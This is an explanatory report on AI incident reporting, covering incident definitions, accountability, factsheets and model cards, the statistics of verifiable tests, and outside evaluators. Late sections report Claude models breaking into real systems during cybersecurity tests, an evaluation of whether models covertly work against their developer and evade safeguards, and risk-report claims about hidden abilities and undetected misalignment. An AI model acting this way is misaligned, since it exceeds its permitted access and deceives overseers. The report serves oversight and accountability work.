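# Incident Reporting by AI Developers: Factsheets, Verifiable Tests, User Reports and Accountability

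## What developers report after release, and what accountability means

Incident reporting by AI developers means collecting information about what goes wrong with an AI system once people are using it, and passing it to those who can act on it. A developer is an organisation that trains an AI model or builds an AI system and offers it to others. A deployer uses a developer's system in its own product or work, as a pharmacy chain does when it builds a chatbot into its app. The developer can publish a document for the general public, report to a government or privately notify another company. Information can also come from outside the developer, from a user who complains or a researcher who finds a fault.

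Aviation, nuclear power and medicine built incident reporting systems long before AI developers needed them. When *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compared nine such industries, only China and the European Union required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can be used for many different tasks. California and New York have since passed their own laws. In October 2026, three US federal agencies issued voluntary practices for incidents that occur while developers train and test advanced AI agents, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). People still disagree about which kinds of reporting the law should require, who should see the information, and whether any of this reporting prevents harm.

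### One wrong dose and the traces it can leave

Suppose a father asks a chatbot how much insulin to give his nine-year-old daughter, who has type 1 diabetes and a high blood-sugar reading. He gave her an injection an hour ago but does not think to mention it. The chatbot calculates a full correction dose without asking about earlier ones. Much of the first injection is still active, so adding a second, which clinicians call stacking, can push her blood sugar dangerously low.

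The family is invented, but *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, a 2026 study, found the same fault in four AI models. Researchers asked the models questions of this sort and counted the answers that could have been unsafe. On the plainest prompts, the share ranged from 34% for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to 98% for ChatGPT's chat interface. When the prompt mentioned a recent injection or meal, such answers became very rare in all four.

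The father's conversation may leave no trace. It leaves one only if someone acts, and what that person records varies considerably from case to case.

The developer might see only a test result. Suppose it publishes a factsheet, a standard document that states a system's purpose, measured performance, safety testing and origin, and updates it every quarter. A new version of the chatbot asks fewer follow-up questions, and the share of unsafe answers on the developer's dosing test rises from 2% to 5%. Readers of the factsheet can learn that dosing advice got worse, but not that a girl went to hospital.

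Hospital pharmacists might test a chatbot with their own questions and find a failure rate far above the developer's figure. Whether that result is convincing depends on whether anyone can repeat it, which can be hard with chatbots. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked freely available chatbots for antibiotic doses for patients with acute kidney injury. The recommended doses varied widely and the researchers could not reproduce them reliably, so they would have learned little from one passed or failed question.

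If the father complains, it will probably be to the business he dealt with directly. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers with a product problem had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a government agency. If he used the pharmacy chain's app, his complaint goes to the chain, and the developer hears of it only if somebody there forwards it.

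A diabetes researcher who reads his angry post could try thirty variants of the question and find that the chatbot skips the follow-up whenever the prompt is short. She would then send the developer a flaw report, which describes a repeatable fault and how to reproduce it. To fix the fault, the developer needs to know which model and version she used, in which country, and whether she reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed twelve reporting systems and found that most collect only the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

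If the girl dies or suffers serious harm, a law such as the EU AI Act may require the developer to report it to an authority by a deadline. Other companies' chatbots may well have the same flaw, so warning other developers, and firms that have built diabetes apps on this model, could protect families who will never hear of this case. Longpre and colleagues found that recipients of flaw reports do not share them by default, so the researcher would have to notify each company herself.

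Some cases become public through lawsuits instead. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed the schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

### Why testing before release misses failures

Developers test for dangerous medical advice before release. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that such tests cover anticipated failures under controlled conditions. Real use adds unplanned uses, deliberate attacks, and behaviour that emerges only in the field. The insulin study suggests how easily a sensible test could go wrong. A clinician who writes test questions may well include the time of the last injection, because clinicians know it matters. The models look safe on those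 questions, but the father leaves the time out of his.

Tests before release can also miss a failure simply because it is rare. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 100,000 dosing conversations, and the developer runs 10,000 test conversations. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%. If users then hold a million such conversations a month, about ten will include a dangerous answer. This calculation is favorable to the developer because it assumes that the test questions resemble the real ones.

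Tests sample only a small part of what users will do, which is reason enough for developers to report incidents after release. Wei and Heim go further and invoke normal accident theory, the view that severe accidents are inevitable over time in sufficiently complex systems, but the case for reporting does not depend on that theory.

Automatic monitoring after release helps, but it also has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of faults in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A monitor that scans the father's conversation would find a polite question and a fluent answer, but no mention of the injection an hour earlier that makes the answer dangerous.

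### Hazard, flaw, near miss, incident

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. In the example, the hazard is that the chatbot tends to recommend a correction dose without asking about the last one. In Wei and Heim's account, a hazard combines with an outside environment (here, parents at home with syringes) and leads to events. They count two kinds of event as incidents: near misses, which could have caused harm but did not, and harm events, which did. From here on, "incident" means only an event in which an AI system contributed to harm, unless a source defines it otherwise.

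A flaw is a repeatable fault in a model or system that could cause harm, whether or not it has. Repeatability matters because everyone expects these systems to make some mistakes. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, give the example of a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is of little use, but a method for getting any email past it may force the vendor to change the product. They add that some errors are intolerable even once, and that how tolerable an error is can only be judged case by case.

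Cattell and colleagues defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. Under that wording, a developer could write "not for medical use" into the scope and argue that it is not responsible for the insulin doses the model gives. Cattell and colleagues recognised this problem and proposed a way to widen the scope to common uses that the developer had not foreseen. Longpre and colleagues later used a definition that avoids much of the problem. "Flaw" is their broadest term, and it covers any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects.

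The larger disagreement is over what counts as an "incident". The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported AI failures. Its current rules, in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), define an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm event to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. An editor decides whether the system is implicated by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. An event counts as near harm only if something independent of the system prevented the harm. For example, it is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

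The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definitions many governments borrow, draws the line at harm that has happened. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote its definition. An AI incident is an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four harms:

- injury or harm to health, including mental health
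- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. The OECD still uses both definitions to sort news stories, according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

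Applied to variants of the insulin case, the two sets of rules give different answers.

| What happens | AI Incident Database | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| A tester gets the unsafe dose and nobody uses it | An issue at most | Hazard |
| The father reads the answer, distrusts it and ignores it | Usually an issue or a product error | Hazard |
| A limit built into the app blocks the dose before he sees it | Usually not near harm | Hazard, if harm was plausible |
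| He has filled the syringe when a nurse on the phone stops him | Incident (near harm) | Hazard (near miss) |
| He injects the dose and his daughter goes to hospital | Incident | Incident; serious if the harm to her health is serious |

Real cases do not always fit one category. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that evaluators reviewed an AI assistant for clinicians in African primary care and judged that 115 of its responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations. Clinicians appeared to adopt 25 of these fully and 42 in part, and did not act on the other 48. Under the OECD's definitions, those 48 are hazards, and the 67 adopted fully or in part are incidents only if a patient was harmed. Under the database's rules, an editor would have to decide whether each clinician who did not act on a recommendation interrupted a chain of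 events already under way or never relied on the answer.

Defining incidents as only those events that caused harm can also greatly reduce the number of reports. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents had harmed nobody.

### What it means to hold a developer to account

Advocates of nearly every kind of reporting say that it makes developers accountable, but the word is vague. The most useful attempt to define it precisely comes from outside AI. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration studying whether European Union institutions answer to anyone, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify to the forum what it did. The forum may question the actor and judge its answers, and that judgement can have consequences for the actor.

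The forum can be a person, such as a minister or a journalist, or a body, such as a court or a parliament. The obligation can be legal, informal or self-imposed. Account-giving usually has three stages. The actor tells the forum what it did and why, the forum questions whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate, and the forum then passes judgment.

Scholars had disagreed about whether the definition of accountability should include punishment. Bovens held that it should include the possibility of punishment, even if nobody ever uses it, because without that possibility there is only "non-committal provision of information". He chose the milder word "consequences" so as not to exclude bodies such as ombudsmen, who often cannot impose a penalty but can still secure redress. Consequences can be a fine, damages or a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose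 them.

By contrast, a factsheet showing that dosing advice has got worse provides information, and a paragraph on the causes would add an explanation. But the developer addresses it to no one in particular and can stop publishing it at any time, unless a law or a promise requires it. No reader has the standing to ask why the new version was released with a worse score, and no one has to reach a verdict. Bovens makes the same point about open government, where transparency may give a forum the facts it needs but does not by itself supply the forum.

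The factsheet can become part of an accountability relation if someone uses it to challenge the developer. A regulator could demand the test data behind the figure, or a deployer could threaten to cancel its contract. The father who complained can also question the developer, but the developer doesn't have to worry about its answer unless a court, a regulator or a newspaper backs him. A private warning to a rival company may save lives without holding anyone to account, since the rival has no reason to judge the developer's conduct.

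That last case matters because reporting can also serve what Wei and Heim call safety learning, which means finding out what failed so that it does not happen again. They observe that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine stop volunteering what they know. Hoefer describes the same tension from the developer's side. A candid report records what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, which is as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer.

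### Who needs to know what

A stakeholder is anyone with a claim to an explanation from the developer. The insulin case has many stakeholders, and no single document would serve them all.

- Users need to know what the system gets wrong before they rely on it, and to hear quickly if an answer they have already acted on was faulty. The father needs a message tonight.
- People affected, such as the daughter, may never have touched the system. They need to learn that an AI system played a part in what happened to them, and where they can complain.
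- Deployers need the affected version, the conditions that trigger the fault and any workaround, so that they can decide whether to switch the feature off.
- Other developers need enough technical detail to check their own models for the same fault.
- Outside researchers and evaluators need examples of real failures to test for, and a way to tell which version they are testing.
- Regulators need to know what happened, how many people it touched, what the developer knew and when, and whether the fix worked.
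- Courts need evidence that separates foreseeable failures from new ones, as Hoefer points out.
- Investors want to know how often failures happen and what they may cost. Insurers, Hoefer adds, want to know which precautions reduce the risk.
- The public and its legislators need figures that they can compare between companies and from year to year.

Each of the main positions on reporting puts some of these needs ahead of others.

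| View | What it wants reported | By whom | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published factsheets | Purpose, safety testing and performance on standard measures | Developers | Everyone |
| Tests that outsiders can check | Results that someone else can repeat or confirm | Developers and outside testers | Everyone, or a trusted checker |
| A legal duty to report | Serious incidents | Developers, and in some laws deployers | A government authority |
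| Confidential reports and shared warnings | Incidents, near misses and known dangers | Developers and their staff | A trusted intermediary and other developers |
| Reports from users and affected people | Harm and near harm as people experience it | Users and anyone affected | The developer, the deployer or a public body |
| Flaws handled like software bugs | Repeatable flaws, whether or not they have caused harm | Researchers and other finders | Those who can fix the flaw, then the public |
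| Narrow duties | Only grave and clearly defined events | The developers of the most capable models | One designated authority |

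## The case for published factsheets with standard metrics

Suppliers of telecommunications and transport equipment often publish a supplier's declaration of conformity, which states that a product meets a given standard and reports the tests supporting that claim. The supplier usually runs the tests itself, whereas certification requires an outside body. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) argued that companies selling AI services should publish similar declarations.

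The group worked at IBM and argued largely on economic grounds. A company that rents an AI service sends in data and gets back an answer, but it cannot see how the service works and often knows less about machine learning than the seller. If buyers cannot tell careful suppliers from careless ones, suppliers gain little from being careful. Arnold and colleagues expected buyers to favour suppliers that published factsheets, and expected peer pressure to eventually make the documents a requirement in practice, much like Energy Star labels on appliances.

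They wanted factsheets to be voluntary at first, partly because nobody had yet agreed on what to ask. They also thought that compulsory outside testing against immature requirements might stifle a young industry. They accepted that certification might follow for the highest-stakes uses, as it has for children's products in the United States. California's SB 53 has since required developers of the most capable models to publish some information.

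The factsheet proposal depends on standard metrics. A supplier that chooses its own measures and test conditions may choose flattering ones, so Arnold and colleagues wanted the industry to define each metric precisely enough for a customer to reproduce the result.

### The questions and a sample answer

The proposed questions fall into five groups:

- Statement of purpose: what the service does, who should use it, and in which fields the supplier has tested it.
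- Basic performance: the test data, the method, the results, and whether an outsider can check them.
- Safety: known biases and risks, how well the service copes with unfamiliar data, and whether people it harms have any redress.
- Security: how someone could attack or misuse the service, and what the supplier would do after a breach.
- Lineage: what data the supplier used for training, and when it last updated the models. An auditor would need these records after an accident.

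Arnold and colleagues filled in the form for two fictitious services. One is a fingerprint checker that a small company sells to lock manufacturers. A call-centre worker types an identification number and presses a finger to a sensor, and the service determines whether the door opens.

The company reports an equal error rate of 3.7% under basic performance. When the matching threshold is set so that both kinds of mistake are equally common, the service rejects 3.7% of genuine attempts and accepts 3.7% of impostors. The company also reports that with a threshold strict enough to keep out every impostor in the test, the service rejects 12.4% of genuine attempts, or about one in eight. This second figure may matter more to a bank.

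The safety answers are more revealing. The company says that the service works less well for children and for people with a history of manual labour, and that there is "no mechanism for redress". It also reports testing for bias on its own employees and other office workers in the building, and finding no systematic differences. Office workers are unlikely to have fingerprints worn down by manual labour, so a buyer who reads both answers can see that the test probably missed one of the groups the company says it serves less well.

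The company answers only "Proprietary" to questions about how it monitors the service for declining performance, how it trained the models and when it last updated them. The format allows this for commercial secrets, but the buyer can at least see which questions the company declined to answer.

### From model cards to system cards

Within months of the first version of the IBM paper, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model. Arnold and colleagues had also asked for results by group, but Mitchell's team made them central. In their abstract, which Workroom Productions quotes, they ask for results by characteristics such as race, sex, location and skin type, and by combinations of them. Combinations matter because a model can score the same for men and women, and for old and young people, while doing badly for older women and younger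 men.

Model cards spread partly through competition. Software developers could choose among hundreds of general-purpose models and passed over those without reliable information, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*. Suppliers of software that detects images of child sexual abuse faced no such pressure because there were so few of them.

A model is only one part of what people use. A chatbot also has hidden instructions, filters and often a search tool, and Arnold and colleagues warned that safe components can form an unsafe system. System cards are meant to cover the whole system, but companies use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes, and many "model cards" also discuss the surrounding system.

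Model and system cards have also grown longer. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 recent model and system cards and reports that the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. Some cards consist mostly of capability benchmarks, while others give much more space to safety tests, the model's behaviour or the decision to release it.

### How 95% can hide 80%

Suppose a developer builds a classifier that decides whether a message to its chatbot describes a medical emergency. It tests the classifier on messages from 10,000 people. The classifier is right for 96.7% of the 9,000 who write in their first language and for 80% of the 1,000 who do not. Overall accuracy is

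(0.967 × 9,000 + 0.80 × 1,000) / 10,000 = 9,503 / 10,000 ≈ 95%.

The headline figure is correct, but the classifier's error rate is 20% for second-language writers and 3.3% for everyone else. Second-language writers make up a tenth of the people tested but account for 200 of the 497 errors.

A factsheet would reveal this if it had a field for performance by group. The field should also give the size of each group. With 1,000 second-language writers, the 80% figure has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, but with 50 the margin would be about 11 points. The factsheet should also separate the two kinds of error, because a missed heart attack is far worse than a false alarm and accuracy counts them equally. If the developer never thought to record who was writing in a second language, the factsheet couldn't report performance for that group.

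In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, including a section on performance by demographic group. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those in the other racial groups. If the test images resemble those the classifier encounters in use, it is more likely to miss abuse of Black children than abuse of other children.

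Rodriguez and colleagues, including Mitchell, credit OpenAI for making the gap visible and say it should now investigate the causes and show improvement. They add that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better, because their makers publish no such figures. As a result, people can criticise only OpenAI, the one company that published. Rodriguez and colleagues name fear of criticism and liability as a major obstacle to publication. A rule requiring every supplier to publish would remove at least the disadvantage of going first.

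### What has to change after release

A factsheet written at release can become wrong even if the developer never changes the system. Suppose the emergency classifier becomes popular abroad and second-language writers grow from 10% to 30% of its users. Overall accuracy falls to 91.7%, although the classifier is no less accurate for either group. Engineers use the term "drift" when the data a system receives in use becomes different from the data used to train and test it.

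Updates to the system can cause the opposite problem. If a new version is right for 97.9% of first-language writers but only 70% of the others, overall accuracy on the original test rises slightly, to 95.1%. A developer that reports only overall accuracy could announce an improvement.

Some fields therefore need updating for as long as people use the system.

| Field | When to update it | What it would show for the emergency classifier |
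|---|---|---|
| Performance by group | With every new version, and regularly on recent messages | Accuracy for second-language writers fell from 80% to 70% |
| Who uses the system | Regularly | Second-language writers grew from 10% to 30% of users |
| Complaints | Regularly, with the amount of use beside the count | Complaints rose from 40 to 60 while messages tripled, so the rate halved |
| Incidents | As the developer confirms each one | The classifier missed a stroke, and the developer has since changed it |
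| Corrections | When the developer finds an error in a published figure | The old figure, the new one and the reason for the change |

Arnold and colleagues covered part of this. In their factsheet, suppliers report how they monitor drift, whether they test the service periodically and how the results have changed. Suppliers must issue a new version whenever the service changes, and they may add test results but never remove old ones, so poor results stay on the record. The form includes a question about redress but has no field for the number of complaints or incidents.

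### What developers publish

Most of the evidence concerns how completely developers fill in these documents. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, as of October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (42.8%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Many cards had empty sections, most often those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact.

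Liang and colleagues also ran a trial in which they wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none. Adding the cards was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. This gives some support to the idea that documentation attracts users, but a download does not show that anyone chose a safer model or used one more carefully.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found similar gaps a few years later. Of the 100 Hugging Face model cards it scored, over 90% described the model's architecture and evaluation metrics, while roughly 60% named uses the model was unsuitable for.

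The best evidence on large companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers 13 companies. Seven submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator independently, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then contest their scores.

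Companies disclosed the least about training data and about what happens after release. They met 29% of the indicators on impact, such as who uses the model and in which products, and 25% of those on usage data. They met 43% of the indicators on monitoring after release, which include whether a company discloses security and misuse incidents and summarises user feedback. All 13 published a log of changes to the model, but only four reported risk tests when they released it.

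The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. The last two scores are not directly comparable, so the 17-point drop does not reliably measure a change in transparency. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators, revised 36 and left nine unchanged, and they made several of them stricter. They also scored a different set of companies, and half as many sent in reports as in 2024, when new information in such reports accounted for much of the rise.

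Some of the decline reflected a real drop in disclosure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, though the new indicators may explain some of that.

The companies' scores partly support the IBM group's market argument. IBM came first with 95, and the next two, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want information about a model because they take on its risks, whereas ordinary consumers can make less use of that information. If that is right, competition will produce good factsheets for a pharmacy chain that rents a model but poor ones for a parent who uses a free chatbot.

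High scores also need careful interpretation, because the index rewards disclosure, however bad the thing disclosed. A company can often earn a point by saying it lacks some information and naming who holds it. IBM and Writer both say they lack key information from their customers about how much people use their models and for what. So even a developer with a nearly perfect score may know little about how its models perform in actual use.

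### Selective, unread and out of date

Critics of factsheets say that developers leave out whatever looks bad. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) audited the public documents for 14 widely used image and video generators. Among those with a card, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and abuse images. Several popular generators, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no public card at all. The audit covered only documents, so a company with no card may still have safeguards.

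*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the cards for models that anyone can download and modify. These cards often include a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" but don't describe the tests, the failures observed or the conditions under which the safeguards weaken. Many also omit whether the developer trained the model on another model's outputs, so a company building on the model cannot tell where the model's safety behaviour came from. The amount of safety information in a card depended more on the developer than on how many people used the model.

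Supporters of factsheets argue that a fixed format makes omissions visible. Few readers of a 30,000-word system card would notice that it lacks a test on children's safety, because nothing marks the omission, whereas a standard form would show a blank field. In the audit of image generators, the researchers similarly drew up a short list of topics and checked each card against it, which made the gaps immediately visible.

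Developers can fill in a factsheet field without saying anything useful. Early editions of the transparency index gave a point for any clear description of a model's capabilities, but Wan and colleagues concluded that statements as broad as "text generation" were useless. They now require a list of the specific capabilities the developer optimised the model for. A safety field should likewise require a named test, a result, the number of cases and a date, and a general disclaimer should count as a blank.

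The obvious reason people do not read system cards is that they are long. An average one would take about two hours to read. Most people will never read one, but they may not need to if journalists, researchers and business customers do, just as small investors rely on analysts to read company accounts. Campsie and colleagues point to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whose analyses of single cards are often as long as a book, as a sign of how hard the cards have become to interpret.

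Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, recommend that companies first ask who will read a document and what decision it should inform. By that standard, a one-page form with the same fields for every developer would suit a pharmacy chain choosing between two chatbots, and specialists could still use the full card.

However, published results can be hard to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that laboratories often test different things, and that two scores on the same benchmark may come from different versions, tools or settings. Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach full marks, and scores on harder replacements can't be compared directly with earlier models' scores on the old tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes an attempt to put published results for language models into one format. The project covers only results that have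 reached its shared database, and it does not include a judgment of whether a score is good enough, since that depends on the use and on local law.

Factsheets go out of date quickly when developers release models often. Free Systems' online catalogue, *Model Cards*, lists nine OpenAI models released between April 2025 and September 2026, or about one every two months. A factsheet updated quarterly would often describe a model that a newer one had already replaced. Arnold and colleagues' rule that every change needs a new factsheet avoids this, but only if users can tell which version they have. Six of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, including Amazon and Meta, disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions.

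Even a complete and current factsheet is the supplier's own account, so someone still has to check whether the figures are true. The fictitious fingerprint company says that anyone could test its service through the interface its customers use, but that no third party has done so.

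## The case for tests that outsiders can check

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues from AI companies, universities and policy institutes argued that a developer's claim is worth little unless others can check it. They observed that many developers had adopted non-binding ethics principles, and that outsiders had little means of telling whether a company followed them. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning statements that could turn out to be false and that people can test against evidence. For example, people can test the claim "Our chatbot gives an unsafe insulin dose in answer to fewer than 1 in 10,000 questions from parents", but "Our chatbot is safe for families" is too vague to test.

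Brundage and colleagues compared AI with air travel, where passengers trust aircraft because of the laws, institutions and technology behind airline safety, not the manufacturers' publicity. They also argued that a developer that cannot tell whether its rivals are cutting corners feels pressure to cut them too, and that this pressure would ease if companies could check each other's claims. Their ten recommendations included research on how to fund outside audits, security features in AI chips, and public money for computing power so that academics could check industry's results.

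They used "verification" to mean evidence that makes a claim more or less likely, not mathematical proof. They also accepted that some important claims are impossible to verify, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to give developers reasons to act in the public interest.

### From a claim to a test someone can repeat

Suppose the developer of the insulin chatbot makes the 1-in-10,000 claim. An outsider can check it only if seven things are in place.

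1. A stated claim. It names the failure, the users and the rate. "Recommends a correction dose without asking about recent insulin" is a failure that two strangers could both recognise.
2. A fixed version. Developers can change a chatbot overnight, so the claim has to cover one named version, including its hidden instructions and filters, and outsiders must still be able to reach it.
3. Known questions. The developer publishes them or leaves them in escrow with someone both sides trust. With escrow, it can also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered a question.
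4. Settings. These include whether the chatbot could search the web, how much randomness went into its answers and how many attempts it had at each question.
5. A scoring rule. The developer fixes it before the test and says who or what applies it. If another AI model does the grading, readers need to know how often it misses a bad answer.
6. Error bars, which show how far the result could have moved by chance.
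7. Someone able to repeat the test, with access, money and permission.

Chatbots often answer the same question differently on different days, so a successful repeat means finding a similar failure rate, not the same answers.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

If a chatbot fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually take as their upper limit the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

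(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A developer that wants to support a claim of "under 1 in 10,000" therefore needs about 30,000 trials with no failures.

That figure assumes a perfect test. With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs some 47,000 trials. If the grader misses one bad answer in five, the developer needs 37,500 trials with no recorded failures. If the developer reached 30,000 trials by asking 1,000 questions thirty times each, and the outcome depends mostly on the question, the test provides little more evidence than 1,000 trials would. The limit is then about 0.3%, thirty times the claimed rate. The developer could also repeat the whole test until no failures appear. A chatbot with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing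 the test once, but a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Outsiders therefore need to know about every run, not only the published one.

Even an honest test with no failures leaves room for a lot of harm. At a billion uses a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100,000 failures a day. The clean test cannot rule these failures out, though it does not show that they happen. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion clean trials, equal to three full days of use.

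Tests before release are much better at finding common faults. With 1,000 questions for each version, a developer can tell a 2% failure rate from a 5% one, because the difference is 3 percentage points, give or take about 1.6. It can learn this before any parent relies on the new version, and can use the same test to check whether a repair worked. For faults of that size, the developer can test instead of waiting for complaints. It still needs reports from actual use to find rare failures and problems that nobody thought to test for, and the test measures wrong answers rather than injuries.

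### Four routes to a check

| Route | What the outsider works with | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public replication | The published test and the released system | That the system has not changed since the test |
| Outside evaluators with privileged access | Internal records, unreleased models and staff | The evaluator's judgment, and the developer's choice of what to show |
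| Formal audit | The developer's claims and evidence, against agreed criteria | The auditor, and the criteria |
| Cryptographic or hardware proof | A proof that a particular model produced an answer | That the questions and the scoring were fair |

Public replication requires the least trust from readers, because anyone who doubts a result can run the test again. It works badly when the system's behavior changes between tests, as Hambrick and colleagues found with antibiotic doses. Researchers also need legal protection if a developer's terms forbid such testing. And the public cannot test a model that the developer runs only internally.

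Evaluators with privileged access can examine more. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside organisations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing six people inside the company for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developer and whether the company's safeguards would detect it.

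Preparing material for outsiders can help a developer find failures it had missed. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates the most capable AI models, staff came across transcripts that the search had missed and that contained a fourth break-in. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The first search had looked thorough, and an outsider who saw only its result would have had no reason to doubt the count.

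A formal audit needs established criteria, such as those accountants have for company accounts. AI safety has few of these. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to cleanly confirm or refute, and that the field lacks the shared understanding needed to write standards. The closest equivalent to an audit opinion is a written review of a developer's own safety argument. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. METR published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated revisions it expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

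Cryptographic proof addresses the much narrower question of which model produced a reply. A chatbot user cannot tell, so a developer could test a careful, expensive model and serve a cheaper one. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a company commit to one model and then prove that this model produced a given reply. The proof does not reveal the model's weights, the closely guarded numbers set during training.

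Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that running a model with FlashProve took about 72 times as much chip time as running it normally, and about 94 times under the heaviest load. A request of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) produces a proof of nearly 19 megabytes, which takes about 17 seconds to check. No company could do this for a billion uses a day, but a test involves far fewer replies. At the reported speed of 110 tokens a second, one chip could prove 30,000 replies of that length in a little over three days. The proofs would fill about 560 gigabytes, and one 24-thread machine checking them in turn would need about six days.

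Those figures are for Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model from Meta, and a larger model would cost more. Anthropic also does not promise that its paper, its formally checked protocol and the running code match in every detail. But a developer could already prove its insulin score for a model of that size. The proofs would establish which model gave the answers, though outsiders would still have to check the questions and the grading.

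Secure hardware is meant to achieve the same result with less computation. A protected part of a chip records which program and model it ran, then signs the record with a key that the chip's owner cannot copy. Anyone can check the signature, but they have to trust the chip's maker and the chip's resistance to tampering. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues recommended building such features into AI chips.

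### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Tests like the insulin one can settle a claim about a failure rate, but developers of the most capable models also make claims that no list of questions can settle. A section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that there is little risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The argument consists of eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they hide, and that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely.

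In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report, which Anthropic gave them. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR revised the review after hearing from the company, without changing its conclusions.

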